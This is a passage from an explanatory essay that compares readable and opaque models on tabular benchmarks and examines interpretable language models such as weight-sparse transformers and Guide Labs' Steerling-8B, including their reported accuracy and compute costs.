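A GAM without pair terms cannot fit all four rows. If it matches the first three, the larger loan adds £40 whatever the rate, so it predicts £60 in the last row instead of £100. A symbolic regression program typically starts with short random formulas, keeps the ones with low error, and changes them, for example by replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign. Eventually it reaches loan × rate ÷ 12. The search takes a lot of computation, and the number of possible formulas grows rapidly with their length.

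### Boosted trees and pretrained networks

Boosted trees also add up many small trees, but each tree can use several features. For the 1,000 loans, the program might start by predicting a 20% default rate for everyone, which is 40 points too low for the riskiest group. If each new tree corrects a tenth of the remaining error, the prediction for that group rises to 24%, then 27.6%, and gradually approaches 60%. With dozens of features, the trees use them in many combinations, so they can no longer be merged into one curve per feature. LightGBM and XGBoost are widely used programs for training such models.

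The best-known pretrained tabular network is TabPFN, whose current versions come from the company Prior Labs. Its developers train it once, on artificial tables. The lender then gives it the 1,000 loans with known outcomes and a new applicant's details, and it returns a prediction in one pass without changing its parameters.

Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) explain in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* how they generate the artificial tables for a similar network. Their program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, links causes to effects with random functions, and picks some of the values as columns and one as the outcome. It then adds noise and missing entries. During training, the network sees the outcomes for some rows and learns to predict the others. The largest version has about 214 million parameters and, according to the training schedule, trained on about 138 million tables. The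 network learns, roughly, to average over all the processes that might have produced a table, giving more weight to those that fit the rows well.

The designers' assumptions about what real tables look like therefore enter through the training data. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another such network, found that better artificial tables accounted for 228 of the 336 Elo points the network gained on tables with numerical outcomes, but only 12 of the 76 it gained on classification. This fits Brooks's argument that human design moves to other parts of a system instead of disappearing.

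These networks are even harder to follow than boosted trees. Checking one prediction by hand would require tracing how millions of parameters act on every row the lender supplied.

### Readable and opaque models compared

Many comparisons measure accuracy by AUC (area under the curve). For the lender, AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table of loans has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. A model that predicts the four true default rates gets the equivalent of 130,000 right, so its AUC is 0.81. The GAM's AUC is also 0.81, because AUC depends only on the ranking and the GAM's slightly wrong percentages put the four groups in the same order.

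Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 13 real data sets, eight of which had yes-or-no outcomes. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM without pair terms and 0.883 for a linear model. Replacing the linear model's straight lines with curves closed half the gap between it and the black boxes. They attribute the rest to interactions. Because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box, someone who chose the best kind for each data set would probably see a larger gap.

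The study's main purpose was to test explanations of black boxes, and those tests also favour readable models. The study used SHAP, a popular explanation method, to extract one curve per feature from a black box, then added the curves up to make predictions. These had an AUC of 0.895, slightly below the GAM's. On this measure, a user who sees a black box only through such curves learns no more about the outcome than a GAM would have shown directly.

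A larger comparison, published in 2022, used 90 tabular data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. Its readable models were decision trees, linear models and rule lists, each with at most seven elements, a limit based on research into human short-term memory. Its black boxes were random forests, neural networks, support vector machines, and very large versions of the three readable types. The best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of the 90 data sets. The difference was small on most data sets, but the black boxes were far ahead on a few and the readable models were far ahead on a few others.

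This study probably overstates how often black boxes win. It picked the best model of each kind by test-set score, which gives the kind with more candidates more chances to win by luck. It also left GAMs and optimal trees out of the interpretable models, though it tested no boosted trees among the black boxes either.

The 2022 study also tested small readable models trained on the best black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. These models did slightly better on average than readable models trained in the usual way, and the gain came from the data sets where black boxes were ahead. The black box may smooth out some of the noise in the data before the readable model is trained.

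GAMs do better in comparisons that include modern versions. Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In that study, EBMs and a neural GAM were among the GAMs that best combined accuracy with readability.

Billa and colleagues compared readable models only with each other, so their study cannot measure the gap between readable models and black boxes. They tested nine methods on 137 data sets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. Their total of 16 methods counts four twice because those four were tested on both types of outcome. EBMs and symbolic regression performed best on numerical outcomes. On yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a data set did not reliably predict which method would perform best.

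They also found that methods designed to keep a model small took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". This is a practical consequence of the hardness results for decision trees. Slow training limits how many features, settings and data sets an analyst can try, even if an hour's wait is no problem for a lender that will use the resulting score for years.

### The effect of pretraining

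TabArena is a benchmark that volunteers update as new methods appear. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that TabArena's curators selected 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates. They excluded tables with duplicated rows, wrong labels or features that reveal the answer, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). TabArena rates methods by Elo, treating each data set as a match and fixing the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

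The table gives some of the October 2026 results listed in *TabAbax*. The last column gives the average percentage by which error would fall if a user switched from that method to the best one for each data set.

| Model | Type | Elo | Possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular (largest) | Pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Pretrained network | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained network | 1,859 | 7.6% |
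| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | GAM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

Boosted trees were the strongest method for about two decades, and the EBM is not far behind them. The last column implies that switching from the EBM to LightGBM would cut the error by about 4%, and switching to Kumo Tabular would cut it by about 17%. Pretraining has therefore widened the gap roughly fourfold. The Elo ratings make the difference look even larger because they reflect how often a model wins but not by how much. They imply that the EBM loses to LightGBM on 71% of data sets and to Kumo Tabular on 98%.

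Tuning explains most of LightGBM's lead over the EBM. The entries for LightGBM, the EBM and the linear model each combine several tuned versions of the model. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM are about level, at 1,192 and 1,184. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than a combination of several, scores 1,220. Tuning does not explain the pretrained networks' lead, because they reach their scores with default settings.

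LightGBM's lead over the EBM also varies with the type of outcome. It is 114 points on the 38 classification data sets and 365 points on the 13 with numerical outcomes.

TabArena's data sets are of moderate size, and their test rows resemble their training rows. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, also includes very large tables and tests models on later periods or on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. The ratings in *TabAbax* imply that TabPFN-3.5 beats LightGBM on 93% of TabArena's data sets but only 79% of BeyondArena's. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that neural networks tuned on each table still do best on large tables and on new groups or periods, although the model matches its best rivals on new groups and periods when the tables have at most 100,000 rows. BeyondArena's results include only one readable method, a linear model, so they do not show how well an EBM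 would handle these conditions.

### Rudin's claim that the trade-off is a myth

In her article against explaining black boxes, Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She writes that complex and simple classifiers often do not differ significantly in performance on tabular data if the features are meaningful and analysts have prepared the data carefully. She points out that a much-copied chart of the trade-off, from an American defence research programme, has no data behind it and no units on its axes.

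One of Rudin's examples is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. She and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won one of the prizes. She reports that interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes on FICO's data. This is good evidence that the organisers were wrong to assume a black box was necessary, but it comes from a single data set.

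Her best-known example is the prediction of re-arrest. CORELS, a program that finds the best short list of rules, produced this model from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
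- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The search took under a minute. The four lines of rules it found had similar rates of correct and false alarms to COMPAS, the commercial score that uses more than 130 factors. The courts were therefore paying for a secret score that was no more accurate than the rules. Because experts designed COMPAS by hand, the comparison does not show that the rules match the best black box that someone could train. For that, Rudin cites two other studies, which found readable methods about as accurate as standard ones at predicting reoffending.

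*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's earlier finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. Selbæk and Hammer's results fit this well. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the black boxes improved on guessing by 0.417 and the GAM by 0.400, or 96% as much. But the GAM ranked 10.0% of pairs wrongly, 20% more than the black boxes, which got 8.3% wrong. Some of the disagreement about the trade-off comes from the choice between these two ways of describing the same result.

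Rudin is right that the trade-off is not inevitable, since readable models did at least as well on 28 of the 90 data sets in the 2022 study. It was also reasonable in 2019 to say the difference was usually small, because the best black boxes then were boosted trees and similar methods. TabArena's newer results are evidence against a general claim that readable models lose almost no accuracy on tabular data. They do not settle whether that claim holds for predictions about reoffending or credit, where noise may leave a pretrained network little room to improve.

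### What decides the size of the gap

The gap varies widely between data sets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares two readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, with XGBoost, using the F1 score averaged over the possible outcomes. The F1 score combines the share of real cases a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

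| Data set | Rows | Better readable model | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Forest type | 581,012 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Hand gestures | 9,873 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

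Noise probably helps explain the small gap on credit risk, since some defaults follow later events such as losing a job. The 2022 study also found smaller gaps on data sets with more noise and larger gaps where a straight boundary separated the outcomes poorly. These results agree with the theory, but the study tested many properties on only 90 data sets, so some of the links may be due to chance.

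Noise may also weaken the pretrained networks. The Kumo program discards an artificial table if a small group of decision trees cannot predict its outcome reliably better than guessing the average would. *TabAbax* warns that such filters remove weak, noisy problems that resemble many real ones, so networks trained this way may do worse on those real problems.

Meaningful features reduce the gap because they already encode some of the structure a model would otherwise have to learn. If the interest table had a column for loan × rate, a linear model could predict the interest exactly. Someone has to know to add that column, so a readable model's accuracy can depend on hand-built structure in its inputs. A credit record already contains summaries that lenders have refined over decades. The gesture data, by contrast, consist of 32 measurements of body movement, none of which is a good indicator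 on its own of which phase of a gesture a person is in.

Interactions matter for the same reason. In the earlier example of a patient who reacts badly to taking exactly one of two drugs, neither drug alone predicts the reaction, so a GAM without pair terms could do no better than chance. Interactions in real tables are usually weaker. Selbæk and Hammer found that adding up one curve per feature could reproduce about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, with a small loss in AUC. EBMs can recover interactions between two features, but a pattern that depends on five features at once is hard to display readably.

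Elhadri and colleagues tried to capture such patterns by training a neural network and then describing its internal features with short rules. Their model scored 0.634 on the gesture data, almost level with XGBoost. But its predictions there used an average of 32 active features, many more than the seven elements that the 2022 study allowed, and the rules do not describe every feature completely. Their description of the model as "fully interpretable" therefore seems too strong.

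The table shows only a weak relationship between the number of rows and the size of the gap, although more rows should help flexible models by reducing their estimation error. The forest data have the most rows and the second-largest gap, but the gesture data have fewer rows than the bank data and a gap almost 13 times as large. Pretraining also makes the number of rows matter less, because a network trained on millions of tables needs less data from a new one. Interpretable models therefore lose the advantage they had on small tables, where flexible models tended to overfit. This is probably a major reason why the gap on TabArena widened.

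### What benchmarks leave out

An average can hide how models perform on the kind of data a user has. Over the seven data sets above, the average gap is 0.061, but five of the gaps are smaller and one is three times as large. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) similarly argues that leaderboards overlook models that are unusually good on particular data sets. The best opaque method also varies, so a hospital that chose its model from TabArena's ranking could have picked the worse one. On two sets of intensive-care records, MIMIC and eICU, XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792, while TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759, according to *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026).

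Benchmarks also keep the data unchanged, whereas analysts can correct their data after reading a model, as Rudin's team did with New York's manhole records. On a single version of those records, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%, which was less than the team gained from the corrections.

A fixed test can even reward a mistake, as one medical case shows. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model, a readable set of rules, indicated that asthma lowered the risk, because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others nobody had noticed. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again with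 a GAM, which a doctor could correct by editing one term. That correction would make the model safer but lower its benchmark score, because the test patients had received the same extra care.

People also make mistakes when they use a model. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, a form with 130 factors contains at least one error 73% of the time, while a form with three factors has one 3% of the time. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes changed bail decisions. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which anyone could see if the score were readable. Judges are supposed to allow for the seriousness themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know COMPAS leaves it out.

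These cases show that reading a model can prevent serious errors, but advocates of readable models chose most of the examples. They don't show how often readers miss a flaw, or how often people find one in a black box by other means. A fairer test would be to give teams of analysts the same flawed records, have some use readable models and others opaque ones, and score both groups on clean data from another source.

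## Language models built to be interpretable

Comparisons on tabular data cannot show the penalty for making a language model interpretable, because text has no ready-made features. Since late 2025, two companies have measured this penalty more directly by building interpretable language models and comparing them with ordinary ones. OpenAI restricted every calculation inside the network and needed far more compute. The start-up Guide Labs restricted mainly the last step and reports a small penalty.

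### Earlier designs

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic changed the function each unit applies to its inputs, so that strongly active units suppress weaker ones. The share of units that people could quickly make sense of rose from 35% to 60%, and the models predicted text about as well as before. But the researchers warned that the change might make some features readable by hiding others.

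A Backpack model, which Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, gives every word a fixed set of "sense vectors". Its prediction is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far, and a person can look up which words each sense makes more likely. But an ordinary transformer calculates the weights, and nobody can read that calculation. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of a GPT-2 with 124 million, so the readable senses took about 37% more parameters.

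Also in 2023, Yu and colleagues at Berkeley derived CRATE from the mathematical goal of compressing data into a few simple groups. Each layer performs one step towards that goal. The researchers call CRATE a white-box transformer because they know the purpose of every layer in advance. But its parameters still come from training, and a person cannot use them to trace how a particular input leads to an answer.

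### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each unit takes input from many others. Training can spread one concept over many units and involve one unit in many concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by giving each unit only a few connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models.

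To measure readability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it alone, called a circuit. They kept the weights fixed and trained an on-off switch for every node, meaning a unit or one of the channels that carry numbers between layers, with a penalty for each node left on. A switched-off node always output its average value from ordinary training text, so it carried no information about the task. The target loss was 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

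On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuits were necessary for these tasks as well as sufficient, since performance on a task became much worse when the team switched off only its circuit.

#### Closing a quotation mark

In one task, the model reads Python code such as `print("hello` and must choose whether to close the string with a single or double quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections and works in two steps.

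An early layer processes the opening token, a bracket followed by a quotation mark. One unit has a positive output for either a single or a double quotation mark, so it acts as a quote detector. Another has a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one, so it records the type.

A later attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string. An attention head compares a number from the current position, called a query, with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value mainly from the positions where the two match best. Here the key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the quote type, and the query is constant, so the head draws mainly on the opening mark. The model is more likely to predict a double mark if the value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

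A person could work through the circuit by hand, so for this one task it meets Lipton's strictest standard, simulatability. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Some of these components also respond to other things in ordinary code.

#### A flaw found by reading

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the output of an open-bracket detector over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket among ten tokens gives 0.10, and a nested list with two gives 0.20, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model can be expected to close it incorrectly with a single bracket.

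Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the sparse model add an extra bracket by placing unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. This is good evidence that they understood the circuit, because they predicted errors on inputs they had not used to find it.

These were favourable cases. The team interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each. The bracket circuit is much less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the explanation have 1,217 more. The team expects complex behaviour in more capable models to involve extremely large circuits, and accepts that some of it may have no simple description.

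#### The cost in compute

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as a dense model of equal ability. This is a severe handicap, because in the Chinchilla fit it took 100 times the compute to halve the avoidable loss. The extra compute is about as large a factor as the estimated 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

Part of the inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. If only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, about 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are by zero. A program could skip the zeros, but only by using the chip's general-purpose circuits. On Nvidia's H100, those circuits perform about 60 trillion operations a second, against 989 trillion for the block-multiplying circuits.

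Training wastes further computation because the program must also calculate adjustments for the zero weights, any of which might need to replace a nonzero one. Many units also end up doing nothing. Better software could recover some of these losses, but Gao and colleagues think sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and that training a frontier model this way is not feasible.

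When the team made a network wider but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. Allowing more non-zero weights lowered the loss but made the circuits larger, so the model became more capable but harder to read. Training on more text generally had the same effect. The team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

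A sparse model might instead help people understand a dense one. In an early test, the team trained a sparse model to match the calculations of an existing dense model, along with translators between the two models' layers. They then switched the sparse model's value for quote type from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply.

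#### What single weights do

A circuit explains one task, but a weight in it may do something different on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could cover everything a weight does. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

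The test of a rule has two parts. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. The first part restores the weight only where the rule applies. If the loss is still 0.001 above its original level, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. The second part restores the weight only where the rule does not apply. If the loss is still 0.008 above its original level, those places account for 20% of the effect. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, so this rule scores 80% and clears the pass mark of 75%. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of the text. In the strictest version of the test, a rule had to pass reliably on ten new samples.

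| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. In these models, sparsity raised the share of readable weights about sixfold, but more than 90% still had no reliable short description. The first column also shows how easily a fluent explanation can seem correct if nobody checks it on new text.

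These results don't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons in a large dense model have one main role. A neuron combines thousands of weights, so it can have a clear role even if no single weight does. The test also measures less than full understanding, because a rule identifies where a weight matters but not what it contributes there.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes a network compute its prediction from concepts with human names. Koh and colleagues introduced the idea for classifiers in 2020. For example, a network that grades knee X-rays first estimates features that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs, and then combines them into a grade.

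Language is harder because no list of concepts covers everything that could affect the next word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how Guide Labs dealt with this. An ordinary transformer produces a long list of numbers for each position, known as the hidden state, and its last layer turns these into a score for every possible token. Guide Labs inserted a module just before the last layer that splits the hidden state into three parts:

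hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model has 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones, which it learns for itself. Each concept has its own list of numbers, and the module multiplies that list by an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the concept is present. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept contributes to a token's score.

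For the earlier sentence about a vet bandaging an otter, "paw" might get a score of 6.0, with 2.5 from the named concept "veterinary medicine", 1.0 from the named concept "wild mammals", 1.9 from the unnamed concepts, and 0.6 from the remainder. If a user deletes "veterinary medicine" at this last step, the score falls to exactly 3.5.

The three parts always add up exactly to the original hidden state because the module calculates the remainder by subtracting the two groups of concepts from that state. The sum would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless. Guide Labs therefore added training penalties for wrong concept estimates, a large remainder, and overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Training also randomly drops some of the remainder so that the model cannot rely on it too heavily.

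Guide Labs also tested a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with no remainder, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, levelled off at about 31%, against 36% with the remainder. Guessing scores 25%, so removing the remainder cut the model's lead over guessing by nearly half. The company kept the remainder, partly because it did not know how this loss in accuracy would grow in larger models.

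#### The concept library

No suitable list of concepts existed for labelling a trillion tokens, so Guide Labs made one. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used a language model from Mistral to tag each one, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones, and the Mistral model named the rest. After merging near-duplicates, Guide Labs trained a smaller model to label the full 1.5-trillion-token collection.

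A language model can give a plausible name to almost any group of words, so the company tested the concepts on people. Nine people saw the typical words for 100 concepts, but not the concepts' names. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and to be incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. The labels mostly make sense to people, but these tests did not check whether the model uses a concept in the way its name suggests.

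### Training with and without the module

Guide Labs trained models of various sizes with and without the module to measure how much it hurts performance, then fitted scaling laws to the results. Some were standard language models, which write from left to right. Others were diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in blocks of 64, in any order.

| Network | Cut in loss from 10 times the compute | Estimated unavoidable loss, in nats (90% range) |
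|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, plain | 13% | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Left-to-right, with concepts | 15% | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion, plain | 11% | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 15% | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

The percentages come from the fitted exponents, which were −0.060 and −0.070 for the left-to-right models and −0.053 and −0.072 for the diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability worsens performance by a small offset that stays fixed with scale. But the offset they describe is a change in the exponent, which sets how steeply the loss falls, so the gap between the curves can't stay fixed. Taken literally, the fits imply that models with the module improve faster and would eventually overtake the plain ones.

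The company doesn't believe this either, and says the steeper slopes probably come from a bias in its smallest models. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest network. The module takes about two thirds of the compute per token at that size and about 4% in a network of 5 billion parameters, by the report's own formula. Small models with the module therefore do unusually badly, and part of the improvement with scale is only this handicap shrinking. The same bias would hide a loss in performance that grew with scale.

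The estimates of unavoidable loss also suggest a problem with the fits. Both models in a pair predict the same text, so adding a module cannot remove any of the noise in that text. Yet the estimate falls by about 0.7 nats in each pair. For the diffusion model with concepts, the 90% range covers almost everything from zero to 2.5.

The report lists compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs for the plain models, a 17-fold range, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for those with concepts, a 31-fold range. Both ranges are much narrower than the three orders of magnitude the report says these experiments span. They overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the direct comparison covers only a tenfold increase in compute.

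### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs then trained Steerling-8B, a much larger diffusion model with the module. It has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, using 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, about 250 times the compute of the largest experiment. The fitted scaling law predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the model reached 2.72. At the fitted slope, closing that gap would take at least 1.8 times as much compute. The forecast was respectable for such a large extrapolation, but it doesn't measure any performance lost to interpretability, because the company did not train a model of the same size on the same text without the module.

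The company instead compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which by its count had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

| Model | Average of seven tests | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
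| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the six models' average of 57.8. The gap looks somewhat smaller because that average includes the two models Steerling-8B beat, which date from 2023. LLaDA is the closest match, since it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, about 1.7 times as many as Steerling-8B, and scored ten points higher. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a harder set of tests, about 26% below the mean of five comparable models.

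These gaps may overstate how much the module hurts performance, because mistakes in training also held the model back. Guide Labs gradually hid more of the text during training, until the model saw only about a fifth of the tokens, and the MMLU score fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. Further training on 150 billion better-chosen tokens, with less text hidden, raised the MMLU score by about 17 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these choices from those of the concept module, but it does show that a model with such a module can reach the level of ordinary models from a few years earlier.

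### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post on the company's website, makes the stronger claim that models trained this way become easier to interpret as they grow. It cites four measures that improved with compute in both kinds of model: how well the module detects labelled concepts, how little the named and unnamed parts overlap, how much of each score passes through concepts, and how well the words a concept promotes match its name.

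The measures are narrower than the word "interpretability" suggests. The first three closely match things the training penalised, and larger networks usually do better at whatever training rewards. The third counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so in the "paw" example it would be 90%, although named concepts supply only 58% of the score. Steerling-8B reached 88% on this measure after its second stage of training.

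Concept detection is hard to judge from the published loss of 0.002. The loss is an average over 33,732 yes-or-no questions, and for any passage the answer to nearly all of them is no. In one test, the company's labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

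The match between words and names is more informative because no training penalty directly targeted it. A Mistral model rated the match from 1 to 5, and its ratings generally rose as the models being tested were trained on more text. But the same Mistral model had written most of the names. Tests with people support the names and, to some extent, this kind of rating, but people did not rate the match in the trained models.

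Guide Labs also used its small models to forecast three of the measures for Steerling-8B in two ways, as shown below. (The forecasts for concept detection were also close, at 0.002.)

| Measure | Forecast from compute alone | Forecast from model size and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of score passing through concepts | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match between words and names (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
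| Overlap of named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The overlap was better than Guide Labs forecast from compute alone, and the company highlights this result. But its more detailed forecast, which fits the small models better, was 0.62, and the actual overlap was two and a half times that, which is too large. Many of the fitted curves also reached the best value a measure can take, so the small models gave little idea of where the improvement would stop.

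Some measures got worse during the large run itself. The match between words and names peaked near 4 in the first third of training and then declined. The overlap stayed low for most of the run and rose sharply in the last third. Guide Labs attributes this to the schedule it used to hide text during training and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept estimates instead of the correct labels. That explanation is plausible, but it means improvement depends on the training recipe as well as scale.

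The company has a commercial interest in Steerling-8B being judged favourably, since it offers the model through a product called Clarity. However, its technical report documents most of these weaknesses, and the company has released the models, so outsiders can run their own tests.

### Readable labels and readable reasoning

A more basic objection is that training a model to produce readable concept labels may not make its reasoning readable. Suppose a model completes "17 × 24 =" with "408". The module might show that "multiplication" and "arithmetic" contributed most to the score. Both labels would be correct, but they would also be correct if the model had answered "418". The layers below the module did the multiplication, and they are as opaque as in any other transformer.

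Madsen and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable", only that it gives reliable answers to specified questions about its outputs. They also acknowledge that most of their concepts describe the topic of a passage. A label such as "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Its calculated contribution would then be correct, but its name would be misleading.

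Steering experiments test whether the concepts have the effects their names suggest. Guide Labs added a concept's list of numbers to the hidden state while the model generated text, then used a language model to score the result. At the end of the main training run, steering introduced the chosen concept slightly better than asking for it in the prompt, scoring 1.07 out of 2 compared with 0.91 for prompting. However, writing quality was much lower with steering, at 0.97 compared with 1.59. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the company steered toward them.

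Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to steering, and the scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. The named concepts therefore influence the output, but a concept that helped describe a prediction did not automatically provide a way to control it.

### Why the two prices differ

| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Part under restriction | Every layer | Mainly the step before the output |
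| What a person can read | The steps of some simple tasks | Named contributions to each token's score |
| What remains opaque | Most complex behaviour | The network below the module, the unnamed concepts and the remainder |
| Reported price | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | About 11% below the average score of models with more compute |
| Largest size | Tens of millions of non-zero parameters | 8 billion parameters |

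The two methods make different things readable and have different drawbacks. OpenAI's method removes most of a network's usual connections, so training has to find a way to do every task with those that are left. It also gives up the block multiplication that makes modern chips fast. Guide Labs keeps the transformer's layers and connections and adds a module that makes up about 4% of an 8-billion-parameter model. With the remainder in place, the module doesn't limit what the last layer can receive. This method's drawbacks are the extra computation and having to train one network for several goals at once.

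The penalty for interpretability was therefore small at least partly because the restriction was loose. When Guide Labs tightened it by removing the remainder, the model became clearly worse, even though the underlying network was still opaque. Similarly, the readable part of a Backpack model needed few extra parameters because an ordinary transformer did the rest of the computation. None of these experiments has produced a capable language model whose computation a person can follow all the way from input to output.

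### Whether the cost grows with scale

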